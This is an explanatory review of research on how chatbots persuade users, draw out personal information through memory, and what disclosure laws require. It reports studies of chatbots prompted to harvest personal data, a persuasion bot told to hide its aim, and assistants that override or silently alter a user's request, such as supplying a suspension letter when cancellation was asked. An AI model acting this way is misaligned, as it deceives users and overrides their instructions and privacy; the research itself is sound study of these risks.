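Whether personalisation appears to make a chatbot more persuasive can depend on the baseline. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a series of political experiments by another team. In the first three, every participant talked to a personalised chatbot, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. In the fourth, the team added a group that talked to an unpersonalised chatbot and found no significant difference between the two groups.

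The effect of tailoring probably also depends on the task. People want different things from a weekend in Rome, so an ad that mentions nightlife to one reader and ruins to another gives each a better reason to go. But a fact about hospital waiting times may be equally relevant to everyone. People in a conversation can also raise their own objections, which they cannot do with an ad, and even a model without a profile can respond to them. A profile would then add little that the model could not learn within a few messages. GPT-4 had instructions to write only a sentence or two at each stage of the debates, so choosing the right point for that opponent may have mattered more than in a long conversation with room for many arguments. No study has tested these explanations directly.

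### When tailoring gets in the way

Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on a subject nobody could already have an opinion about. They told 407 people in Britain about an invented city that was planning a flood barrier and experts who recommended setting money aside for its risks. Participants then talked to an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated.

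Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. Some versions explained them through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, so a keen cook might have read about flood barriers in terms of a kitchen. Some also used a warm tone, with praise and emojis. The table shows how far average confidence in the experts fell, in points out of 100.

| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No reference to the participant's background | 11.5 | 4.0 |
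| Explained through the participant's background | 4.4 | 8.2 |

The plain assistant influenced people most, although its lead over the one that was both warm and tailored was not significant. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, or that tailoring and praise may have made people suspect the assistant was trying to persuade them. Averaged over both tones, tailoring reduced the assistant's influence by 1.7 points, with a confidence interval from a 6.4-point reduction to a 2.9-point increase. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a large gain in influence from this kind of tailoring than for a loss.

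Tailoring made no detectable difference to decisions. Of the people who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54 and 60 per cent rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it later approved it. Every participant talked to an assistant, so we can't rule out that some would have changed their minds without one.

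The tailoring was also obvious, because the researchers told participants that the assistant would use their background, and the assistant said in its answers that it was doing so. An assistant that chose different arguments for different people without telling them might have had a different effect.

### Four weeks with a friendlier assistant

A longer relationship might make personal information more useful. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the assistant friendlier or colder with a *steering vector*, an adjustment to the model's internal activity as it writes. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user.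 The researchers also randomly assigned whether the assistant remembered previous conversations and whether people discussed emotional topics or politics.

Participants noticed the memory, rating how much the assistant remembered at 84 out of 100 when it had memory and 33 when it didn't. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the assistant, and made it seem only slightly more like a friend (3 points). In the five-day trial described earlier, closeness also grew with or without memory.

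Friendliness mattered more. Compared with people who had a cold version, those with a friendly one felt 10 points better understood, were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and relied on the assistant about 3 points more. These effects were strongest at moderate levels of friendliness. Among people whose assistant had no memory, the friendly versions also seemed 13 points more personalised, so friendliness can apparently make people feel known even when the assistant has little information about them.

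These measures concern attachment, which might make people easier to persuade, but the trial does not show that it did.

### When history overrides a request

Memory can also influence what an assistant does for its user. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term *relational schema lock-in* for cases where an assistant's picture of a user, built up from earlier exchanges, overrides a new instruction. Yang collected public reports of this behaviour, which cannot show how common it is, and then tested six models on a simulated user.

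The simulated user was an executive who had removed a colleague. After ten rounds of discussing that decision, the executive changed course and asked for a message announcing the new decision. The models supplied the message in 197 of 270 runs, and 71 of those messages contained unrequested changes. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests without the earlier discussion, they supplied all 130 messages.

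A third study involved 360 real people and an assistant whose replies Yang had written in advance. Participants worked with it on a letter supporting an investment, later decided to withdraw, and asked it for a cancellation letter. In one group of 60, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change. Forty-five people sent it, including 11 who still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. This group's ratings of how intent the assistant was on changing their minds were no higher than those of people who had received the right letter.

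The shared history may have contributed little to this result. The letter acted as a default, and no group received it without first working with the assistant. In two other groups, the assistant openly questioned the decision, quoting the participant's own earlier reasons in one group but not in the other. In the group that saw the quotes, 47 per cent sent the cancellation, compared with 55 per cent in the other, a difference well within the range of chance. The history also came from a single session, so the study did not test a memory built up over months.

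### A simulation of group opinion

Personalised assistants might also affect how opinions spread between people. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements. Language models played both the people and the assistants they consulted, so the results are predictions about human groups.

The researchers measured influence as the difference between a group's average rating with an assistant and the same group's average without one, on a five-point scale. An assistant told to disagree changed the average by 0.123 when it had no information about the user, and by 0.211 when it had the user's profile. A profile also increased the influence of an assistant told to agree, but made no significant difference to that of a neutral one. When the disagreeing assistant had only the user's previous answer,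 its influence was slightly lower (0.098) than with no information.

The benefit of a profile could result from testing on simulated people. A simulated person consists of little more than a profile, so an argument tailored to the profile addresses nearly everything that could affect the simulated person's response. Real people also have experiences and loyalties that no profile includes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier case in which simulations of users predicted that personalised chatbots would increase environmentally friendly behaviour, but real participants who used them behaved no differently from those who used unpersonalised ones. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test.

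### Whether averages hide the people most at risk

An assistant could do harm by swaying only a few people. It could find those who are easily led, gain their trust over months and approach them when they are least able to resist. If it did, the small average effects would understate the risk. The evidence for each part of this argument is uneven, and no experiment has tested all the parts together.

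The argument's first assumption is that tailoring affects some people far more than others. This is possible, since the average of 0.43 points could come from a gain of 8.6 points in one person in 20 and none in the rest. But even at the top of the confidence interval, no more than about one person in 30 could have gained 20 points, unless tailoring made the assistant less persuasive to others. There is little evidence that an especially susceptible group exists. In the flood-barrier experiment, no personality trait predicted how far people's confidence shifted. Researchers could look for such a group by testing the same people repeatedly, with and without tailoring, to see whether the same ones respond each time.

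The assistant would also have to identify these people. The best evidence that it could is a simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to single out gullible users using hints in their descriptions. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants grew sadder about parting from the assistant while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. But the researchers identified these people from a month of ratings, and the trial does not show that an assistant could have picked them out in advance or that they were easier to persuade.

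It is also uncertain whether trust grows over months and makes people easier to persuade. During Kirk and colleagues' four-week study, participants became sadder about parting from the assistant but felt less understood by it. Those with friendly versions came to believe more strongly, by 5 points, that AI can be conscious, but this effect did not appear in a separate trial with a single conversation. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who considered the assistant honest and unbiased moved further towards its view, but people who felt comfortable relying on it moved less. The researchers measured trust only after the decision, so being persuaded may have raised it. Velez and colleagues found no sign in their eight-week experiment that hidden persuasion built up. A direct test would randomly assign people to hear the same argument from either an assistant they had used for months or an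 unfamiliar one.

There is least evidence about timing. An assistant connected to a sleep tracker could recommend a mattress on the morning after a bad night, when the user is tired and keen for a solution. But most experiments have people talk to the assistant at times unrelated to how they feel. A sleep app could test this by making the same honest offer on randomly chosen mornings and checking whether it raised sales more after bad nights than after good ones.

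## How assistants lead users to reveal more about themselves

Users themselves provide much of the information that an assistant uses to tailor its answers or to time an offer for the morning after a bad night. How much they reveal depends partly on whether the assistant asks questions, shares personal details of its own or seems human. An assistant with a memory can also draw out details without being designed to.

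### Returning a confidence

People who hear something personal tend to offer something personal in return. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that people also revealed more to a computer that gave some information about itself before asking a question than to one that only asked. They did so even though the computer described matters such as its weight and performance, referred to itself in the third person ("this computer"), and gave no sign of having a private life. The sequence of the exchange also affected what people revealed, and a second experiment indicated that intimate exchanges could change how consumers behaved in later interactions.

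A language model can produce very personal disclosures about itself, but these don't always lead users to reveal more. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reports that users have revealed more to chatbots that disclosed something first, but that the benefits depend on whether the disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot that talked about itself had the opposite effect to what the researchers expected. It described supposed past conversations with other people, and participants may not have regarded this as genuine sharing. Similarly, a user who mentions sleeping badly might find it absurd if a chatbot claimed to lie awake at night too.

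Simpler techniques can also increase disclosure. According to research reviewed in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024), people reveal more when a chatbot asks for one thing at a time than when it asks for everything at once, as a survey does. Small talk also leads people to reveal more. Some people tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person because they believe a machine handles information more securely. They may be wrong if the company that runs the chatbot keeps the conversation.

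### A human name or a promise to forget

Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had 22 people talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as a human research assistant called Sam and the other as "Chatbot D12". Both asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that participants wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. But they rated D12 as slightly friendlier and gave it more emotional answers. The sample is very small, and word count is a crude measure of disclosure, since someone can write at length about their exercise routine without revealing much.

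Larger studies give a mixed picture. *Digital Confessions* compared disclosure to humans and chatbots in an experiment with 286 people. Participants rated their disclosures as equally intimate with both. They feared judgement less with the chatbot and trusted the human more, but only feeling anonymous directly affected how intimately they confided. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than humans only when it was labelled as human. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, observed what 222 people actually disclosed. Human-like features could make a chatbot seem closer but also unsettling, and people who trusted it did not necessarily tell it more. Zhang and Zhu conclude that actual sharing works differently from the intention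 to share, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask people what they would reveal.

An assistant can also present itself as someone who will soon forget what the user says. People sometimes confide in a stranger on a train because they will never meet again. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested this framing with 127 people, who each had two short conversations with a chatbot about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember anything, and to the other half as a "friendly companion" that would get to know them. One conversation was about loneliness and relationships, and the other was about hobbies and tastes.

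When the questions about loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable disclosing to the stranger (5.92 on a seven-point scale) than to the companion (5.20). Some found the companion's questions intrusive so early on. When the conversation about hobbies came first, comfort did not differ significantly, and people enjoyed the later emotional conversation more with the companion. Answers averaged 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, but this difference was not significant. The framing therefore affected how disclosing felt, but may not have affected how much people wrote.

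The stranger promised to forget what people wrote, but the software logged it in both versions. The researchers used the logs only for debugging and word counts and did not read them. Users of a commercial chatbot can't easily check such a promise either, so a company could make people more comfortable by promising to forget what they write, but still keep all of it.

### Chatbots with instructions to collect personal data

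In these experiments, the researchers chose harmless questions or kept the answers private. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what happens when whoever deploys a chatbot wants to collect personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three freely downloadable language models with four kinds of system prompt:

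- a baseline version with an ordinary system prompt
- a direct version with instructions to ask for personal information at every turn
- a user-benefit version that was meant to help with the user's request before asking
- a reciprocal version that also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality

Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and learned the study's full purpose at the end. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories.

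People revealed almost nothing to the baseline version of the assistant. They revealed the most to the direct and user-benefit versions, with no significant difference between the two. They revealed less to the reciprocal version, but still significantly more than to the baseline. The most common details were age, hobbies and country, although some people also mentioned health conditions or income.

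The simplest explanation for why users revealed more to the other three versions than to the baseline is that those versions asked more often. In 85 per cent of its conversations, the baseline rarely asked for personal data, while the other three asked at similar rates. The reciprocal version asked about as often as the direct one but received fewer details, so reciprocity didn't increase the total. Moon's result suggests the opposite, but her computer talked about itself, whereas this chatbot told stories about other people. The user-benefit version may have done no better than the direct one because the direct one also often helped people first.

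Reciprocity did change how the questions felt. Participants considered the direct and user-benefit versions riskier than the reciprocal version and the baseline, and found the questions those two asked less relevant and less justified. They expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct version and a fifth of those with the user-benefit version. One person who wanted advice about changing jobs expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and age. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version, though a few people found its stories inauthentic. Its questions followed from what the person had said, and people trusted it about as much as the baseline.

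Some participants gave false answers to protect themselves. The researchers checked answers from a sample of those who admitted this against the recruitment platform's records where they could, and confirmed 40 cases. Of these 40 people, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit version, four to the reciprocal version and three to the baseline. The count of personal details includes false ones, so it overstates how much usable information the direct and user-benefit versions collected. Zhan and colleagues consider reciprocity the most effective strategy overall, partly for this reason. But they did not count true and false details separately, so it is unclear which version collected the most true ones.

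In an additional test, people could fill in a form before the conversation in return for a more personalised chatbot. Only 24 per cent gave any personal data, compared with over 90 per cent of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to ask for it. A form makes its purpose obvious and is easy to skip, while ignoring a question mid-conversation can feel rude.

People saw little risk in the reciprocal version, but this is only indirect evidence about awareness, because they may have known exactly what they had revealed and thought it harmless. They could not know the chatbot's aim, and rating a question as justified does not show that they guessed why it was asked. The three models were also small or mid-sized, and are now more than two years old. The largest collected significantly more information than the other two without seeming riskier, although people did notice that it asked for too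 much.

### How ordinary memory draws out detail

An assistant can also collect more than users intend to give, even without instructions to do so. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) describes a loop that starts when an assistant uses its memory normally.

Suppose the poor sleeper mentions sleeping worst when their shifts change, and the assistant stores this. Weeks later, they ask for a quick recipe, and the assistant suggests a stew that will keep until after a night shift. The sleeper replies that this is perfect because the ward only has a microwave. The assistant's record now indicates that they work in a hospital. When they next ask about money or holidays, the assistant may assume a nurse's pay or rota, and the sleeper may confirm that too, without ever having been asked what they do for a living.

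Kaneko and colleagues call any reply that puts forward a value for a personal attribute a *mention*. A mention may state the value ("as a nurse"), ask the user to confirm it, or *presuppose* it by giving advice that suits only some people, as the stew recipe does. An open question such as "What do you do?" is not a mention. The user can confirm the value, correct it, decline to discuss it or say nothing about it. Software then summarises the conversation for the record, and the assistant uses that summary in later replies.

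To study the loop, the researchers simulated 300 users, each based on a real but anonymous respondent to a US census survey. Each user had 24 attributes, including age, occupation, income, marital status, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, played the users and brought everyday requests to an assistant in 80 sessions. Four other models took turns as the assistant. In one condition, the assistant could read its record of earlier sessions. In the other, software kept the same kind of record but hid it from the assistant. Any difference between the records therefore came from the assistant using its memory during conversations.

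After 80 sessions, a model reading the record could correctly infer 59.3 per cent of the attributes when the assistant had used its memory and 53.3 per cent when it had not. These figures give less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income. If all 24 attributes counted equally, the difference would be between one and two attributes. Most of what the model inferred could therefore be inferred without the assistant using its memory, because people mention their circumstances when they ask for help. But the gap generally grew with the number of sessions, and stronger models inferred more from the same records.

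Simulated users wrote fewer words when the assistant had a memory, presumably because they did not have to repeat themselves, so longer conversations do not explain the effect. Early on, the memory records sometimes revealed less.

| Share of user messages that gave an attribute's value | Memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| First session, when the memory was empty | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Opening messages of later sessions | 21.2% | 20.5% |
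| Messages after the assistant had replied in later sessions | 18.5% | 12.1% |

Only the last difference is significant. Users wrote their opening messages before the assistant had said anything, so the table suggests that the assistant's replies caused the difference. When the assistant had memory, 38 per cent of its replies mentioned a value that had come up only in an earlier session. Most of the extra disclosures confirmed such values, and they mainly concerned attributes the user had already hinted at. The loop therefore turned vague hints into definite facts more than it uncovered new subjects.

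The researchers also tested whether each mention made later ones more likely. From session 41, they had another model remove every mention of a randomly chosen group of attributes from the assistant's replies. Over the next ten sessions, users stated 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 attributes whose mentions were left in. The researchers calculated that the removal would have prevented about 9 disclosures per 1,000 attributes if a mention affected only the user's next message, but it prevented 21. A fact that a user confirms goes back into the record, where it can prompt further mentions.

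### Why correcting and refusing also give something away

A user who corrects a wrong assumption usually reveals the right answer. If the assistant assumes that the poor sleeper has a husband, replying "I'm divorced" corrects the mistake but also discloses the user's marital status. If the user doesn't correct the mistake, it can persist. In the simulation, about 3 per cent of replies carried forward a wrong value from an earlier session, and users corrected it in 31 per cent of these cases. When they neither corrected it nor declined to discuss it, the wrong value entered the new summary 65 per cent of the time, and the model inferred it again at the next check 46 per cent of the time.

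Refusing to discuss something can be informative too, because people with something to hide refuse more often. In a version of the simulation where users had instructions not to state their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it in 21 per cent of cases, and those with insurance in 7 per cent. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users are uninsured. On average, 2.1 of those 10 would decline, and so would 6.3 of the 90 insured users. The chance that someone who declines is uninsured is then

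2.1 / (2.1 + 6.3) = 0.25, or 25 per cent.

One refusal raised the estimate from 10 to 25 per cent. The model that read the records also guessed "uninsured" more often after a refusal. It was then right about 41 per cent of uninsured users instead of 27, but about only 71 per cent of insured users instead of 90. Refusing therefore exposed some uninsured users and caused some insured users to be mislabelled. These percentages depend on what Claude Sonnet 5 treats as sensitive when it plays a person, and real people may refuse for other reasons.

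Kaneko and colleagues conclude that users cannot leave the loop on their own. That is true within the conversation, but the simulated users could not delete an entry or switch memory off, as users of some commercial assistants can. Deleting "married" without replacing it would remove the error and reveal nothing new in the conversation, though this would help only users who knew the entry existed.

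### A pilot with eight people

The simulated users were built from the attributes the researchers were looking for, so the loop might work differently with real people. In a small pilot, eight participants brought their own requests to an assistant in 30 sessions. Its memory was switched on or off every five sessions, and half of the participants started with it off. The researchers asked them not to directly state any of eight attributes, including age, income and occupation.

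By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the eight attributes for each person. Across the group, it first inferred 31 attributes correctly in sessions with memory and seven in sessions without. Sessions with memory had the higher count for every participant. Participants let about 80 per cent of the assistant's mentions pass without correction and confirmed about 11 per cent.

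The pilot also tested awareness more directly than most studies of disclosure do. For each attribute that the model had inferred correctly at the end, the researchers asked participants whether they remembered stating it. Seven of the eight participants had at least one attribute they did not remember stating, for a total of 9 out of 34. In most cases, then, people did remember, even though they had agreed to withhold the information. The nine cases do not necessarily reflect poor memory, because the model could have worked out the answer from hints. Either way, these participants had not noticed what they revealed or allowed the assistant to infer, even though they were more guarded than ordinary users. Eight people are too few to show how common this is.

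### Keeping the memory and dropping the assumptions

The researchers then tried to weaken the loop by adding a short instruction to the system prompt: the assistant should not state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. The assistant could still draw on what the user had previously asked for, tried or preferred. The table gives the averages for the two freely downloadable models they tested this on. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, meaning how well they followed on from earlier sessions.

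| | Attributes inferred | Replies with a mention | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 31% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 54% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory with the instruction | 53% | 12% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, with users' messages anonymised | 49% | 35% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, with stored summaries anonymised | 51% | 39% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The instruction removed essentially all of the extra exposure caused by memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. Anonymising the text protected users better but lost most of the improvement in coherence. When a stronger model read the records, the instruction still worked in three of four comparisons, and in the fourth the reduction was not significant. The instruction does not reduce the 53 per cent that a record reveals anyway. Companies that earn money from knowing their users may also not want to use it.

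### Five days of advice about relationships

The best test of memory with real people is the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, which compared assistants that had a memory, a profile from a questionnaire, or no personal information about the user. After each conversation, participants rated how deep and intimate it had been. These ratings rose steadily in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. Participants also answered a questionnaire about their overall self-disclosure at the end, and the groups did not differ on that either.

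The researchers also had a language model count the disclosures in what people wrote. The count increased by about 0.25 a day in the memory group and 0.16 a day in the control group. It averaged 3.34 over the five days with memory and 3.04 without (*d* = 0.25), a difference that was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These analyses were exploratory.

The trial measured many other outcomes. The table shows how the two personalised groups differed from the control group. It omits closeness and the ratings of how personalised the assistant seemed.

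| Outcome | Memory | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Regret about sharing information or about decisions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| How creepy, competent, useful, appropriate or likeable the assistant seemed | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Following the assistant's advice | Lower on the first day | Lower on the first day, then rose faster |
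| Accepting impossible suggestions | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | Slightly more (*d* = 0.17) | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice | No clear difference | Higher (*d* = 0.29) |
| Thinking it acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Lower (*d* = −0.23) | Lower (*d* = −0.16) |
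| Thinking it acceptable to seek care from chatbots | Lower (*d* = −0.16) | No clear difference |
| Thinking it acceptable to share intimate information with AI | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In one task, people listed uses for a paper clip and could copy suggestions from an AI, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. People using an assistant with memory copied more of the good suggestions but no more of the impossible ones, which does not suggest that they trusted it blindly.

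Most of the larger changes happened in every group. Over the five days, participants found the assistant more competent and useful, and followed more of its advice. By the end, they also considered it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI than they had before the study. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated use. That is plausible, but no group went without an assistant, so answering the same questions repeatedly may also have contributed. The topic also changed each day, and people may confide more when discussing personal boundaries than when discussing what makes a healthy relationship.

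The control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the profile group did not. The researchers suggest that an assistant that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine and is therefore less likely to replace a friend. The trial did not test this explanation.

### What people know about how much they have revealed

The number of disclosures rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, but self-reported intimacy did not. Akbulut and colleagues cautiously raise the possibility that people whose assistant had memory may have told it more without noticing, and there are good reasons for caution.

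Someone can disclose more without disclosing anything more intimate, and would then be right to give the conversation the same rating. The count treats all disclosures alike, so preferring red wine to white counts as much as admitting to an affair. The extra disclosures in the memory group were mostly opinions and personal experiences, not facts such as age or occupation. This limits how far the trial supports the loop that Kaneko and colleagues describe, which concerns such facts.

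Participants also rated the depth of their conversations, not the number of things they had revealed. If the researchers had asked them to estimate that number, or to list what the assistant knew about them, a mismatch with the chat log would have been evidence that they didn't realise how much they had revealed. In the small experiment with Sam and D12, participants wrote more to Sam and also felt they had disclosed more, so people can sometimes tell when they are revealing more.

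A better test would also record how sensitive each disclosure was. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) sorts messages into those with sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content, those that mention the user without such content, and those that do not mention the user. Researchers could combine this with a memory test like the one in the pilot, and ask participants a week later what they had told the assistant. They would also need to ask what participants think the assistant could infer, because users can remember every message without realising what the messages imply together.

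### How users judge what an assistant infers

Monteiro and colleagues used a tool to show 18 ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the users rated at least one inference 1 or 2.

Participants were much less comfortable with an intrusive inference when it also surprised them. Average comfort was 1.74 in those cases, compared with 3.17 when the inference seemed intrusive but unsurprising. When surprised, participants objected less to what the system knew than to how it could have found out. One woman read an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and demanding coursework, and was taken aback by how much she had shared with OpenAI. She had apparently not realised how much her messages revealed when taken together. Her reaction is a clearer sign of earlier unawareness than a difference between two rating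 scales.

Participants had reservations about some inferences even when they were accurate. They considered 166 of the 215 inferences accurate, but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or feelings. Another participant was uneasy about an accurate inference from legal records concerning gender identity, given the political climate. Other inferences were uncomfortable because they were wrong. In one case, the tool took a detail from a job advertisement the participant had pasted into the chat and treated it as a fact about them.

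Comfort also depended on who would use an inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI company, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that take actions. One participant reasoned that they had made a deal with the company to get help with emails, and that the deal did not include anyone else.

These participants had volunteered to run their chat histories through a research tool, so they may be more relaxed about privacy than most people. They also chose about half of the inferences they rated, and might have been less comfortable with a random selection. Participants wanted to be able to fix wrong inferences and to keep others from using correct ones. Kaneko and colleagues' results complicate fixing wrong inferences, since the safest way is to delete the wrong entry without asking the user for the right one.

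### When revealing more is worth it

Revealing personal information is often sensible. Someone who sleeps badly gets better advice if they mention that they work rotating shifts, and someone too embarrassed to tell a doctor how much they drink may find it easier to tell a chatbot first. *The Rise of AI Companions* notes that substantial research links self-disclosure to better psychological well-being, although much of this research concerns disclosure to other people. Cox and colleagues say mental health experts often recommend disclosure because it can reduce stress and encourage reflection and support. An assistant that made people guarded could also do harm.

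One way to judge a question is by whether the answer could change the advice. The time of the last coffee or a list of medicines could change it. A full name or an employer's name rarely would, as the participant who wanted career advice from Zhan and colleagues' chatbot recognised. The test is less useful for emotional conversations, where being able to say something may matter more than the advice.

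It also leaves out what happens to the answer later. The poor sleeper may be glad to have mentioned their drinking when it leads to good advice, but not if a health insurer's assistant can read it a year later. Akbulut and colleagues suggest judging personalised assistants by whether users would endorse their disclosures on reflection, and making it easy for users to find and remove what they no longer want to share. However, users can only reflect on disclosures they know they made, and the poor sleeper didn't realise that mentioning the microwave on the ward while talking about stew revealed something about them.

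## What users must be told and whether it reduces the influence

The poor sleeper gave away where they work without noticing, partly because nobody had explained what the assistant does with what it learns. Lawmakers usually respond to this kind of ignorance by requiring a notice. On the mattress retailer's website, a notice could reveal any of five things:

- *identity*: "You are chatting with an AI."
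- *sponsorship*: "The maker of this mattress paid us to show it first."
- *tendency*: "This assistant may agree with you even when you are wrong."
- *aim*: "This assistant has instructions to sell you a mattress."
- *data use*: "We keep what you tell us and use it to choose offers for you."

New laws on chatbots mostly require that users be told they are talking to an AI. In experiments, such notices have done little or nothing to reduce an assistant's influence. Telling users what the assistant is trying to achieve worked much better in the one experiment that directly compared the two kinds of notice.

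### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots in the European Union to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The official text (European Commission, *Article 50*) makes an exception where this is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception narrowly, and rule it out for systems open to a general public that includes children or people who know little about AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

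According to the guidelines, the notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about what an AI tells them, trust it to the right degree and avoid relying on it too much. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a line in the terms and conditions is not, nor is calling the program an "assistant". The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or AI companions, so an assistant that discusses insomnia may need to repeat the notice.

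The duty covers AI agents, which must also reveal on whose behalf they are acting. An agent ordering blackout blinds would have to identify itself to a person at the shop, and again to its user when it asks for approval to pay. The duty does not cover text auto-completion, so it would not require notice of the suggestions that shifted people's opinions while they wrote.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left this duty unchanged but gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can read. The Commission does not accept such marks as notice to users, who cannot see them.

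American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* requires the operator of such a chatbot to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The section comes from SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is artificial and that they should take a break. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026. It also notes that customer-service bots are exempt, so the mattress retailer's assistant would probably fall outside the law.

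New York already had a law on companion chatbots, S-3008C, with similar transparency rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A newer New York bill, S9051B, would stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. Ibrahim and colleagues, who tested warnings about flattery, cite the bill as an example of lawmakers' interest in warning labels. Article 50 does not require a warning that an assistant tends to flatter its users.

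The rules on disclosing sponsorship and an assistant's aims come mainly from older consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from misleading people about a product's main characteristics. It also requires traders to make their commercial intent clear if the context does not and hiding it would be likely to change what people buy. A mattress shop that posed as an independent sleep adviser would probably breach this rule. On the shop's own website, users can infer from the context that the shop wants to sell them something, but not what instructions the assistant has.

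The rules for political advertising are more demanding. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes Regulation (EU) 2024/900, which requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If an advertiser used personal data to target someone, that person must also be told the main criteria and the logic behind the selection. The regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think it would be a better model for chatbot disclosure than a label about AI.

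The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to tell people why they collect personal data and who will receive it. Companies normally do this in a privacy policy, separate from the conversation in which people reveal things. The EU's AI Act also requires notice of emotion recognition, but defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An assistant that guesses from the wording of a message that a user is depressed would not need to give that notice.

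### A label compared with a statement of purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the idea behind Article 50 in the last week of July 2026, just before it took effect. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot presented as outreach from a campaign. They took the policies and the chatbot's instructions from the large political study by Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing policies on which people had been relatively easy to persuade. They instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

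People were randomly assigned to three groups. The first saw no notice. Before the conversation, the second saw a card with the Commission's "AI generated" label, which stated that their partner was a chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout. The third group's card had the same label but added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had been told to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice people had seen.

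Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the statement of purpose. After allowing for people's starting views, the label made a difference of 0.06 points (90 per cent confidence interval −1.97 to 2.08).

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and the whole interval lies well inside that range. They can therefore conclude that the label had little or no effect on persuasion in this setting, not just that they failed to find one.

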